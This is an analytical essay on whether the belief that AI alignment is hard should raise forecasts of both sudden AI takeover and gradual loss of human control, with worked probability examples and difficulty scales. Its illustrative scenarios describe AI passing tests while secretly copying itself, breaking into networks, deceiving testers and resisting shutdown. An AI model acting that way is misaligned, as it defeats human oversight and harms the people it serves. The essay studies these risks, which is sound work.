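# Alignment difficulty as a shared cause of sudden AI takeover and gradual loss of human control

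## The two scenarios and the belief said to drive both

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely advanced AI is to end in disaster for humanity and about how fast it will advance. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in weeks or months. In a slow takeoff, this takes several years or more. Some people think the risk of disaster is high in both cases because they think alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend, is hard to achieve.

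A critic can object that it is a mistake to become more worried about both scenarios after learning something new about AI, because the two exclude each other. The same AI progress will not take both three months and ten years. On this view, any probability assigned to a sudden disaster is unavailable for a gradual one, so evidence for the first should count against the second.

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, suggests what kind of mistake this might be. In a survey of climate experts, those who expected severe damage from warming and had little confidence in current efforts against it were more opposed than their colleagues to geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Heninger found this backwards, since the most worried people should be the most willing to consider other remedies. He thinks respondents first decide how bad things are overall and then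 answer every specific question from that general sense of doom. He suspects something similar happens in AI alignment research, where the questions he thinks deserve separate answers include how abrupt takeoff will be and how hard it is to teach an AI a system of values. He admits that he has no good evidence for this, only a vague impression, and that some answers ought to go together. The criticism therefore applies here only if there is no good reason for beliefs about alignment difficulty to go together with beliefs about the two disasters.

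The belief that alignment is difficult was once part of an argument about sudden disaster only. Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), traces how it spread. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the alignment problem with the assumption that AI would jump in ability instead of improving gradually. His argument needed the jump to explain how one system could get far enough ahead to overpower everybody else, why people could not solve alignment by trial and error, and why a system might behave well until it no longer had to. Later writers, chiefly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, kept the alignment problem but dropped the assumption of a jump. They argue that human values will eventually fade from prominence unless somebody solves the alignment problem before advanced AI spreads through the economy.

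Alignment difficulty may be a common cause of both scenarios, in which case someone who comes to believe that alignment is difficult should raise their estimates of how likely both are. A less charitable reading of this history is that people kept a conclusion after giving up the premise that had supported it.

Some people do hold both worries. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, grants an optimist nearly everything: a smooth takeoff, informative experiments on near-human systems, growing control over superhuman ones, defences that prevent runaway self-improvement, and a moderate chance that superintelligent AI is somewhat nice. The exception is a full solution to alignment, and without one Raemon guesses that most biological humans die, or die out, ten to eighty years later. Raemon says the guess is quite uncertain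 and considers the assumptions far too optimistic.

### Takeoff, takeover and erosion

The term "takeoff" has caused a lot of confusion. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, separates five things people mean by a dramatic takeoff. It may be fast, discontinuous (much faster than past trends would have predicted), or concentrated (leaving one actor with far more powerful AI than anyone else has). It may also be an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI progress in a loop, or involve recursive self-improvement, in which one particular system keeps improving itself. Any of these can occur without some of the others. For example, a takeoff can be fast but still follow earlier trends, with many actors at similar levels and no feedback loop.

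Here "fast" and "slow" refer only to calendar time. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the use of these words to also describe how smooth progress is, which is a different property. Progress can be both smooth and quick. Raemon's scenario, for instance, is smooth, but that alone does not determine how many years it takes.

A takeover happens when misaligned AI systems irreversibly seize control from humans. For example, a company's best system might go from helping its engineers to outperforming them at everything within six weeks. It passes every test they give it, but meanwhile it has copied itself onto thousands of computers elsewhere, broken into other companies' networks, and acquired money and human helpers. When the engineers try to switch it off, they can't, and the government finds the same a day later.

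In erosion, also called gradual disempowerment, humans lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, with no seizure of power and no identifiable day on which they lose control. For example, companies in a country might replace first their clerks and then their directors with AI over twenty years, because the companies that do so beat the ones that don't. Elections would still take place, but the winners would govern through systems that no minister could follow, and a minister who overruled those systems would bring the economy to a halt.

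The distinction between these two scenarios resembles one already in the policy literature. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports a distinction between passive loss of control, where people hand important decisions to AI out of competitive pressure or trust, and active loss of control, where AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. Neither definition specifies a length of time. The International AI Safety Report's general definition, quoted in the engineering analysis *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), does not specify one either. It defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control".

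Power concentration is a third danger, distinct from both scenarios, in which a few humans use AI that obeys them to gain control over everyone else. Because the AI may be perfectly aligned with the people giving it orders, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats human takeover as a separate challenge from AI takeover.

### Speed and outcome

Much of the debate pairs sudden AI progress with sudden disaster and gradual progress with gradual disaster. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a "decisive" hypothesis, on which the risk from superintelligent AI lies in abrupt large-scale events, with an "accumulative" one, on which smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. The gradual erosion of human control is similar to the accumulative hypothesis, but it can run its course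 without a collapse, while society continues to function.

Her accumulative case also shows that a slow process can end quickly. How fast AI improves, what kind of disaster follows, and how long the disaster takes are separate questions. Pairing the speed of takeoff with the kind of disaster gives four combinations.

| | Takeover | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | One company's system outgrows its makers in six weeks and seizes control before outsiders know it exists. | AI far surpasses humans within months and seizes nothing. Institutions too slow to keep up hand it their decisions and later cannot take them back. |
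| **Slow takeoff** | After ten years of steady progress AI runs power grids, police forces and armies. Then, within days, the systems stop obeying. | Companies and governments replace people over decades, until what people want no longer affects what happens. |

Carlsmith and Christiano both defend the lower left cell. Carlsmith argues that power-seeking AI can pose serious risks without a fast or concentrated takeoff, or any of the other three dramatic kinds, though he thinks each can make an important difference. He notes that some people assume catastrophe requires one of them, but his own argument assumes none. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) similarly describes a sudden breakdown that comes after AI is already at work across the economy.

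The case for the upper right cell is more indirect. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to living through 1925 to 2025 with all the same inventions, but with people awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People in that position would understandably delegate to AI that could keep up, especially if they would otherwise decide too late, though MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that people would gradually lose control.

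The word "gradual" is also misleading here. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the term to "slow takeoff". The process is gradual compared with the standard story of sudden takeover, but it may not take many years. Human control could erode after a takeoff lasting a few months and be gone within a decade.

### When the scenarios exclude each other

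The critic's objection assumed that a sudden disaster and a gradual one are mutually exclusive, which is true only if the two are defined so that they don't overlap.

Takeoff speed is the easiest part to define. The definitions above leave a gap between "months" and "several years", so anyone making numerical estimates must choose a cutoff within it, such as two years. The exact cutoff matters little as long as the forecaster uses the same one for every estimate.

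Takeover and erosion are harder to separate, because one history can contain both. Suppose people hand AI more and more of the economy for fifteen years, and in the sixteenth year the AI systems that run the army refuse an order and take charge. This could be called a takeover or the last stage of erosion. A forecaster who counts it as both has counted one disaster twice, and the two estimates no longer cover mutually exclusive outcomes.

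Counting only the first irreversible loss of control puts each possible future in exactly one cell of the table. If humans acting together just before the refusal could still have taken back control and survived doing so, the refusal was the moment of loss, and the history counts as a takeover after a slow takeoff. If they had already passed the point of no return in, say, year twelve, the history counts as gradual erosion, and the later refusal doesn't change that.

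Mowshowitz's account already contains a version of this rule. He expects gradual disempowerment as the baseline "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first". An early takeover would prevent erosion that might otherwise have happened, so a higher chance of takeover can lower the overall chance of erosion. Similarly, a rise in fatal heart attacks can reduce cancer deaths without cancer becoming less dangerous, because a patient who dies of a heart attack at sixty cannot die of cancer at seventy. Someone who says that erosion is 40 per cent likely may mean its probability if no takeover comes first or its overall probability, and the two can differ greatly.

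The probabilities of the four cells need not add up to 100 per cent, because some futures fall outside all four. AI may never far surpass humans, people may keep control throughout, or a small group may use obedient AI to seize power.

Even with this rule, erosion is hard to observe. Christiano doubts that there would be any single point at which people agree that things have gone wrong, and two careful forecasters could date the loss differently after looking at the same fifteen years. A slow decline may also not stay slow. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for showing a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise and fight over AI, and he thinks that this could reverse the course of events or abruptly interrupt it. If he is right, some futures that look like erosion for their first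 ten years will belong in another cell, or outside the table altogether. Forecasters therefore have to classify each history as a whole, including how it ends, rather than by its early years.

From here on, unless otherwise noted, "the fast scenario" means a fast takeoff that ends in AI takeover, and "the slow scenario" means a slow takeoff that ends in the erosion of human control. This leaves out fast takeoffs that end in erosion and slow takeoffs that end in takeover, one of which Carlsmith and Christiano both take seriously, but it keeps the calculations short and matches the critic's framing of the objection.

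One belief can raise both estimates only if two mutually exclusive dangers can become more likely at the same time, which is a question of arithmetic. If they can, the next questions are what "hard" must mean for the belief to affect both estimates, whether difficulty leads to takeover, whether it leads to erosion or easier alignment would instead make erosion more likely, and whether difficulty is correlated with takeoff speed. The last questions are what numbers forecasters have given and how far new evidence should move each estimate.

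## The arithmetic: how two exclusive dangers can both become more probable

People who estimate the danger of a fast takeoff may mean either of two probabilities. The conditional danger is the probability that AI takes over if a fast takeoff happens. The joint probability is the probability that a fast takeoff happens and AI then takes over, which equals the conditional danger multiplied by the probability of a fast takeoff. Somebody who thinks fast takeoffs are deadly but unlikely will therefore give a high conditional danger and a low joint probability.

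Conditional and joint probabilities are easy to mix up. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, gives a 20 per cent chance that the first AI systems humans can no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't eliminate it, he sees "an additional 30% chance" of some other permanent harm, for example because the systems obey an abhorrent regime. The 30 per cent applies only to futures that escape the first disaster. If systems that want to eliminate humanity always succeed, those are 80 per cent of all futures, so the joint probability of the other harms is 24 per cent. The total is then 44 per cent, rather than the 50 per cent a reader might get by adding the two original figures.

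### The formula and a running example

Suppose alignment is either hard or easy. In reality difficulty comes in degrees, but two values are enough to show how the arithmetic works. By the law of total probability, the conditional danger of a fast takeoff is an average of the danger if alignment is hard and the danger if it is easy, with the probabilities of "hard" and "easy" as weights:

P(takeover | fast) = P(hard) × P(takeover | fast, hard) + P(easy) × P(takeover | fast, easy)

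The vertical bar means "given". The formula for a slow takeoff is the same, with erosion in place of takeover. The weight on "hard" should be its probability given a fast takeoff. Using P(hard) instead assumes that alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are independent, which may be false.

Since P(easy) is 1 − P(hard), the formula can also take this form:

P(takeover | fast) = P(takeover | fast, easy) + P(hard) × gap

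Here the gap is P(takeover | fast, hard) minus P(takeover | fast, easy), or how much more dangerous a fast takeoff is if alignment is hard than if it is easy. As a forecaster becomes more confident that alignment is hard, the conditional danger rises if the gap is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and falls if it is negative. If both gaps are positive, the forecaster should therefore raise their estimates of both conditional dangers.

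The running example is a forecaster who is sure that some takeoff will happen and gives a 40 per cent chance that it is fast and a 60 per cent chance that it is slow. These numbers, and those in the forecaster's other assumptions below, are invented.

| | If alignment is hard | If alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of takeover, given a fast takeoff** | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| **Probability of erosion, given a slow takeoff** | 0.4 | 0.15 |

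At first the forecaster is 30 per cent confident that alignment is hard. The conditional danger of a fast takeoff is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.25, and that of a slow takeoff is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.225. The forecaster then reads some discouraging research and becomes 70 per cent confident that alignment is hard, but keeps the other inputs the same.

| | "Hard" at 30% | "Hard" at 70% |
|---|---|---|
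| **Conditional danger of a fast takeoff** | 25% | 45% |
| **Conditional danger of a slow takeoff** | 22.5% | 32.5% |
| **Joint probability of the fast scenario** | 10% | 18% |
| **Joint probability of the slow scenario** | 13.5% | 19.5% |
| **Every other outcome** | 76.5% | 62.5% |

All four estimates of danger rise. The conditional danger of a fast takeoff rises twice as much as that of a slow one because its gap is twice as large (0.5 against 0.25). It matters which number a forecaster reports, because conditional and overall probabilities can rank the dangers differently. After reading the research, the forecaster thinks a fast takeoff is clearly more dangerous than a slow one, but still thinks gradual loss of control is slightly more likely to happen than sudden takeover, because they consider a slow takeoff more likely.

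### Where the extra probability comes from

The joint probabilities of the two scenarios add up to 23.5 per cent before the update and 37.5 per cent after it. The extra 14 points come from futures in which neither scenario happens. The probability of a fast takeoff without a takeover falls from 30 to 22 per cent, and the probability of a slow takeoff without erosion falls from 46.5 to 40.5 per cent. The overall probabilities of fast and slow takeoffs stay at 40 and 60 per cent.

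The two disasters cannot both happen, but it is possible that neither will, so both can become more probable at once. The critic's objection would be right if exactly one of them had to happen, because one could then become more probable only if the other became less probable.

*The Zero-Sum Fallacy in Evidence Evaluation* (Pilditch, Fenton and Lagnado, 2019) reports this mistake in three experiments with 49, 193 and 201 participants. People tended to dismiss evidence that two competing hypotheses predicted equally well, as if it could not support both. That reasoning is valid only when exactly one of the hypotheses is true.

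Pilditch, Liefgreen and Lagnado (2019), in *Zero-sum reasoning in information selection*, give the example of a medical test that cannot distinguish between two diseases. Suppose a patient has a 10 per cent chance of having each disease, independently of the other. The test is positive 90 per cent of the time if the patient has only one disease, 99 per cent if the patient has both, and 1 per cent if the patient has neither. A positive result raises the probability of each disease from 10 to about 50 per cent.

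In that example a patient can have both diseases, whereas the two AI scenarios exclude each other. But this makes little difference to the result. If no patient can have both diseases, and 80 per cent of patients have neither, a positive test still raises the probability of each disease from 10 to about 48 per cent. The test stops being informative only if every patient has exactly one of the diseases, in which case the probability of each is 50 per cent both before and after the test.

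Causes of death are another example. According to *Smoking-related general and cause-specific mortality in Estonia*, men who smoked died of lung cancer at about 33 times the rate of non-smokers, and of chronic ischaemic heart disease at 1.9 times the rate. The lung cancer figure is imprecise (the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 13 to 82), but both rates are clearly higher. Someone who learns that a man of sixty smokes should therefore think him more likely to die of lung cancer before seventy, and also more likely to die of heart disease before then, although he can't die of both. Both probabilities can rise because the probability that he lives to seventy falls.

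Over a smoker's whole life, however, a higher chance of dying from lung cancer means a lower chance of dying from some other causes, because everyone dies of something. Similarly, when forecasters in a survey must divide 100 per cent of the risk among several kinds of disaster, some shares must fall whenever others rise, even if the forecasters think every kind has become more probable.

### Limits on how far both estimates can rise

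The joint probability of each scenario cannot exceed the probability of its kind of takeoff, so in the running example the fast scenario is at most 40 per cent likely and the slow scenario at most 60 per cent, however hard alignment is. This limit doesn't apply to the conditional dangers. If a hard alignment problem made disaster nearly certain after either kind of takeoff, a forecaster who was sure that alignment was hard could put both conditional dangers close to 100 per cent.

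Someone can therefore consistently believe that a fast takeoff would be 90 per cent likely to end in takeover and that a slow one would be 90 per cent likely to end in erosion, but not that each scenario is 90 per cent likely to happen. *Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) illustrates the rule with a lost set of keys. A person can reasonably think there is a 50 per cent chance that the keys are in the front door and a 50 per cent chance that they are in the kitchen, but can't reasonably be 90 per cent sure of each.

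Very pessimistic forecasters have little room left to raise both estimates, so the critic's objection is partly right about them. Suppose someone puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 40 per cent and both conditional dangers at 95 per cent. More bad news about alignment can add at most two percentage points to the joint probability of the fast scenario and three to that of the slow one. Evidence about takeoff speed can change these probabilities much more, but in opposite directions. If the probability of a fast takeoff rises to 60 per cent, the fast scenario rises from 38 to 57 per cent and the slow scenario falls from 57 to 38 per cent.

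Another limit is that a takeover can follow a slow takeoff. Such a takeover falls outside both scenarios, but it can happen first and pre-empt the gradual loss of control. Medical statisticians call dangers that can pre-empt one another competing risks, as in *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling for estimation of the risk*.

Suppose the 0.4 and 0.15 in the example are the probabilities of erosion *if no takeover comes first*, and that after a slow takeoff a takeover comes first 30 per cent of the time if alignment is hard and 5 per cent of the time if it is easy. The overall probability of erosion after a slow takeoff is then 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 if alignment is hard and 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1425 if it is easy. As the forecaster becomes more confident that alignment is hard, the conditional danger of erosion still rises, but only from about 18 to 24 per cent. It would fall if a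 takeover came first in more than about 64 per cent of slow takeoffs with hard alignment.

### Correlated events and correlated estimates

It may still seem odd that estimates of two exclusive events can rise and fall together, since the events themselves are negatively correlated. If AI takes over after a fast takeoff, the slow scenario has certainly not happened. The usual measure of how two events go together is their covariance:

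covariance = P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)

Two exclusive events never happen together, so P(A and B) is zero and the covariance is −P(A) × P(B), which is negative whenever both events are possible. In the running example, the covariance is −0.0135 when the forecaster is 30 per cent confident that alignment is hard and −0.0351 at 70 per cent. It becomes more negative because both scenarios have become more probable.

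People's *estimates* of the two scenarios can be positively correlated even though the scenarios exclude each other. Suppose a hundred forecasters agree with every number in the example except the probability that alignment is hard. Those who think it is 30 per cent will estimate the two scenarios at 10 and 13.5 per cent, and those who think it is 70 per cent will estimate them at 18 and 19.5 per cent. Anyone with a higher estimate for one scenario will also have a higher estimate for the other, so in this example the estimates are perfectly correlated.

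If the forecasters disagree about takeoff speed instead, the correlation is negative. Suppose they all think alignment has a 50 per cent chance of being hard. One who gives a fast takeoff a 20 per cent chance will put sudden takeover at 7 per cent and gradual loss of control at 22, while one who gives it a 60 per cent chance will put them at 21 and 11. Real forecasters disagree about both alignment difficulty and takeoff speed, so the correlation between their joint probabilities could be positive, negative or close to zero.

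Research on conspiracy theories shows how hard these correlations are to interpret. *Dead and alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) found, in a study of 137 people, that participants who gave more credence to the theory that Princess Diana faked her death also tended to give more credence to the theory that she was murdered. In a second study, about Osama bin Laden's death, belief in an official cover-up accounted for a similar correlation. Many people took such results as evidence that conspiracy theorists believe contradictions.

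But a positive correlation can arise without anyone believing both theories. In *Just Dead, Not Alive*, van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in four studies with 7,641 adults and found the same positive correlation, which they attribute mostly to people who accepted the official story and so rejected both alternatives. Among people who rejected the official story, the overall correlation was negative. Some people who agree with both theories may mean only that each is possible. In *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019) interviewed students who had endorsed incompatible theories, and some explained the theories as possible versions of what had happened.

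Miani and colleagues argue that researchers should instead treat answers as probabilities and check, for each person, whether the probabilities of incompatible claims add up to more than 100 per cent. They reanalysed eight earlier studies with 8,590 participants and found that the strongest believers in conspiracy theories had a 91 per cent probability of failing this test. So it was reasonable to suspect these believers of incoherence, even though the correlation was poor evidence for it.

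The same check works for forecasters if it uses joint probabilities, but passing it doesn't show that a forecaster has good reasons. Someone who raises both estimates out of a general sense of doom, as Heninger suspects some people do, may still keep their total within 100 per cent. A correlation between the two estimates across forecasters doesn't reveal their reasons either, because either general gloom or a view about alignment could raise or lower both estimates together.

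### Reichenbach's common cause principle

The idea of explaining a correlation by a common cause goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. According to his principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) presents it, if two events happen together more often than they would by chance and neither causes the other, they must have a common cause that makes each more probable. The common cause must also "screen off" one event from the other, meaning that once someone knows whether the cause is present, learning that one event has happened doesn't change the probability of the other.

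In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a theatre troupe often fall ill on the same night because they eat at the same restaurants. Suppose the food is bad 10 per cent of the time, and each actor has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill if it is bad and a 10 per cent chance if it isn't. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If their illnesses were independent, both would be ill on about 2.9 per cent of nights, but the shared food raises this to 7.3 per cent. Bad food screens off the two illnesses from each other because, once we know the food was bad, the leading man's illness is no further evidence about whether the leading lady is ill.

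In the running example, alignment difficulty makes both scenarios more probable but doesn't screen them off from each other. If alignment is hard, each scenario has a probability of 24 per cent. Screening off would then require both to happen 5.8 per cent of the time (0.24 × 0.24), but they are mutually exclusive. Difficulty can still be a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that the principle does not require every common cause to screen off its effects.

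The principle does fit two related claims, "a fast takeoff would end in takeover" and "a slow takeoff would end in erosion". Both can be true, although only one can ever be tested. Similarly, a bridge made of bad steel may be liable to collapse both under a heavy lorry and in a storm, although it will collapse only once. Suppose the two claims are independent once the difficulty of alignment is known, and alignment has a 30 per cent chance of being hard. The probability that both are true is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 8.25 per cent. Without the common cause, it would be only 0.25 × 0.225 = 5.6 per cent. Learning that a fast takeoff would end in disaster is therefore some evidence that a slow one would too.

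The common cause also slightly raises the covariance of the two scenarios. If the forecaster is 30 per cent confident that alignment is hard, uncertainty about difficulty adds 0.0063 to the covariance and the scenarios' exclusivity subtracts 0.0198, which gives −0.0135, as before. The positive contribution disappears if the forecaster is certain about difficulty either way, because a common cause produces a correlation only when its presence is uncertain. If the forecaster is already certain that alignment is hard, difficulty can't explain why new evidence should raise both estimates.

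### Jeffrey's rule

In the running example, the forecaster went from 30 to 70 per cent confidence in "hard" and kept every other assumption fixed. The usual way to update on evidence is to become certain of some fact and then use the probabilities conditional on that fact. That doesn't cover this case, since the forecaster is still unsure whether alignment is hard. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule, which Wagner, in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey’s Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, sets out. With only two possibilities, hard and easy, it is:

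new P(A) = new P(hard) × old P(A | hard) + new P(easy) × old P(A | easy)

A can be any event. For the fast scenario, the old conditional probabilities are 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 if alignment is hard and 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 if it is easy. The new probability is 0.7 × 0.24 + 0.3 × 0.04 = 0.18, which matches the table.

The new 70 per cent has to reflect everything the forecaster knows, including what they knew before reading the research, so a colleague who reads the same research shouldn't simply copy the number. The two can share the change in the odds instead. The forecaster's odds that alignment is hard went from 3:7 to 7:3, an increase by a factor of about 5.4. If the colleague started at 50 per cent and finds the research equally telling, the same factor brings them to about 84 per cent.

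Jeffrey's rule works only if the evidence leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged, which Wagner calls the rigidity condition. Similarly, Jeffrey writes in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that ordinary updating is right only if the newly accepted proposition keeps the same relevance to every other proposition.

Real evidence about alignment can easily break this condition. Suppose the forecaster learns that a widely used AI system has been deceiving its testers for a year, and becomes 70 per cent confident that alignment is hard. The discovery also causes a scandal, and governments start to require human approval for important decisions. The forecaster now thinks that if alignment is hard, a slow takeoff has only a 20 per cent chance of ending in erosion, down from 40. The probability of erosion given a slow takeoff therefore falls from 22.5 per cent to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 18.5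 per cent. The forecaster can reasonably become much more pessimistic about alignment and somewhat less worried about erosion at the same time.

### What the example assumes

Nothing in the arithmetic stops one belief from raising both estimates. Whether the belief that alignment is hard should do so depends on whether the following assumptions are true of AI:

- **"Hard" means the same thing for both scenarios.** If takeover depends on one kind of difficulty and erosion on another, evidence for one kind may be irrelevant to the other.
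- **Hard alignment makes takeover more likely after a fast takeoff.** The example puts the gap at 0.5.
- **Hard alignment makes erosion more likely after a slow takeoff.** The example puts the gap at 0.25. If easy alignment led people to hand over more decisions to AI, the gap could be negative.
- **Alignment difficulty and takeoff speed are independent, or nearly so.** If hard alignment made a fast takeoff much more likely, the joint probability of the slow scenario could fall even while both conditional dangers rose.
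- **New evidence about difficulty leaves the conditional probabilities unchanged.** Otherwise the forecaster has to revise the numbers in the first table as well as the probability that alignment is hard.

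## Choosing a meaning of "alignment is hard" that fits both scenarios

The running example gives alignment a 30 per cent chance of being hard without specifying what "hard" means. Some meanings make the argument too easy. Suppose "alignment is hard" just means that advanced AI will end in disaster. Takeover after a fast takeoff is then certain if alignment is hard and impossible if it is easy, so the formula for the conditional danger shrinks to:

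P(takeover | fast) = P(hard | fast)

Both estimates are now probabilities of the same disaster. A forecaster who becomes more confident that alignment is hard will raise both, but only because they express the same pessimism in different words. Heninger would then be right to suspect a general sense of doom.

Defining "hard" as "people will fail to align AI in time" is less obviously circular, but failure also depends on how much effort people make. A company might lose control of its AI because alignment was beyond its abilities, or because its managers skipped an easy check to beat a competitor. Difficulty can explain failure only if people can fail at an easy problem and succeed at a hard one. The running example allows for both, since 10 per cent of fast takeoffs end in takeover even if alignment is easy, and 40 per cent avoid takeover even if it is hard.

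### Olah's diagram

Many discussions of difficulty start from a diagram that Chris Olah, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, posted in 2023. It runs from "trivial" through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and P versus NP to "impossible". (P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.)

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, uses the diagram to judge how hard alignment is. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, he thinks alignment is no harder than building the steam engine, and expects them to succeed. But he thinks it could well be as hard as the Apollo program, because developers haven't yet had to oversee systems whose work is too complex for people to check. They have caught systems that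 behaved well for the wrong reasons, but those systems were bad at hiding their reasons.

*If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* argues that people could fail at alignment even if it is easy. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle without brakes, which earlier steam machines had never needed, and he allegedly crashed it into a wall. Later engineers could learn from such accidents, but people may not get a second attempt after losing control of a superintelligent AI. A developer might also know how to align its system but skip the work because it fears losing a race. Even if alignment is easy and the techniques keep working on more capable systems, the post's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10 per cent chance that misaligned AI causes human extinction.

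A commenter on the post objects that a charitable reading of Olah's diagram already includes the need to succeed on the first attempt. If AI developers get only one attempt, alignment is harder than the steam engine. This reading also suits the arithmetic better, because having only one attempt makes the problem harder, while the risk that a company skips work it knows how to do is part of the danger that remains when alignment is easy.

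### Research labour

*How Hard a Problem Is Alignment? (My Opinionated Answer)* (2026) puts numbers on Olah's labels by roughly estimating how much work each problem took. Most of the estimates came from AI chatbots.

| | Person-years of work | Period |
|---|---|---|
| **Steam engine safety** | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 1700 to 1900 |
| **Rocketry up to the end of Apollo** | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 1903 to 1972 |
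| **P versus NP** | 3,000 to 6,000 so far, perhaps 6,000 to 60,000 in total | From 1971 |
| **AI safety and alignment** | 3,600 to 27,000 so far | From 2001 |

Alignment is 10 to 20 per cent finished, by the post's guess. Its middle estimate of the work done so far is about 10,000 person-years, which would put the total at 50,000 to 100,000. That is more than steam engine safety took, but far less than Apollo took.

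This measure involves neither disaster nor takeoff speed, so "hard" can mean the same number of person-years in both scenarios. But labour doesn't capture everything that makes a problem hard. P versus NP comes after Apollo on Olah's diagram, although by these estimates it needs only about a hundredth of the work. Few people can work on it, and a government can't get the missing idea by hiring 400,000 engineers. Beyond Apollo, according to the post, the diagram measures how much a problem depends on a new way of thinking.

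AI labour further complicates this measure. The post suggests that trustworthy AI systems might do millions of person-years of alignment work in a few years, with humans planning and checking it. Even P versus NP may not stay out of reach. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a computational complexity blog, discusses whether AI-assisted proofs will change what people know about it. A forecaster who measures difficulty in person-years must therefore say whether AI labour counts. If it does, how long the work takes depends partly on whether people can trust the AI doing it, which is itself an alignment problem.

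### Which techniques are enough

Sammy Martin's *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (2023) turns Olah's diagram into a scale of techniques. The level of difficulty depends on which techniques are needed to align transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly.

| Level | What is enough |
|---|---|
| **1** | Ordinary training, after which AI does the common-sense version of what people ask |
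| **2** | Careful training on human feedback |
| **3** | Further feedback from AI that imitates human judgement |
| **4** | AI help for people supervising work they couldn't judge alone |
| **5** | Research by aligned AI into better supervision |
| **6** | Inspection of a system's internal workings for signs of deception |
| **7** | Experiments on contained systems that could cause a catastrophe |
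| **8** | A theory, worked out in advance, of how AI generalises from its training |
| **9** | A replacement for deep learning, the method behind current AI |
| **10** | Nothing, because alignment is impossible |

The levels are only a ranking, so level 8 isn't twice as hard as level 4. Martin suspects large jumps in difficulty between levels 5 and 6 and between levels 7 and 8. The scale makes disagreements concrete, because a technique either works on a given system or doesn't. A follow-up, *How difficult is AI alignment*, describes what people should expect to observe at different levels.

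However, from level 8 up, Martin also assumes a "sharp left turn", in which a system suddenly becomes so much more capable that earlier alignment techniques stop working. A forecaster who moves from level 5 to level 8 is therefore more pessimistic about alignment and also expects a more abrupt jump in ability. Using these levels to define "hard" would build a link between difficulty and takeoff into the definition.

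The scale also fits takeover much better than erosion. Deceptive systems, which might try to seize control, become a problem from level 4. Failures that resemble erosion appear at the easy end, such as at level 2, where developers can get AI to do roughly what they intend, but competition may still lead companies to train it to pursue crude goals like a higher share price. Martin notes that the scale covers only technical alignment, not how hard it is to avoid an AI catastrophe overall. Evidence that the true level is 7 rather than 2 would make takeover more likely, but it wouldn't obviously make erosion more likely.

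### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost or lost performance of using an aligned system instead of a less aligned one. Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Alignment tax* describes a worst case in which aligning a system eliminates all of its performance, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and no system.

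In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike separates lost performance from the cost of development and the delay before release. He suggests measuring lost performance by the extra computing needed to make up for it. If an aligned system has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match an unaligned system, its performance tax is 100 per cent.

How much a tax matters depends on what the AI is for. Leike thinks even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers would leave for a cheaper rival. A company could accept needing ten or even a hundred times the computing for AI that does alignment research internally. If that research would otherwise cost 1 per cent as much as developing the next AI system, a 1,000 per cent tax raises its cost to only 11 per cent.

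A technique can therefore be practical in one scenario and impractical in the other. A technique that takes three months to apply but doesn't reduce performance would come too late in a six-week takeoff, while companies in a ten-year takeoff would barely notice the delay. If another technique works at once but makes AI 10 per cent more expensive to run, a company could easily afford it for six weeks but might lose its customers over ten years. Someone who says that the alignment tax is high should specify whether they mean delay or lost performance. Otherwise they may consider delay when estimating the danger of takeover but lost performance when estimating the danger of erosion.

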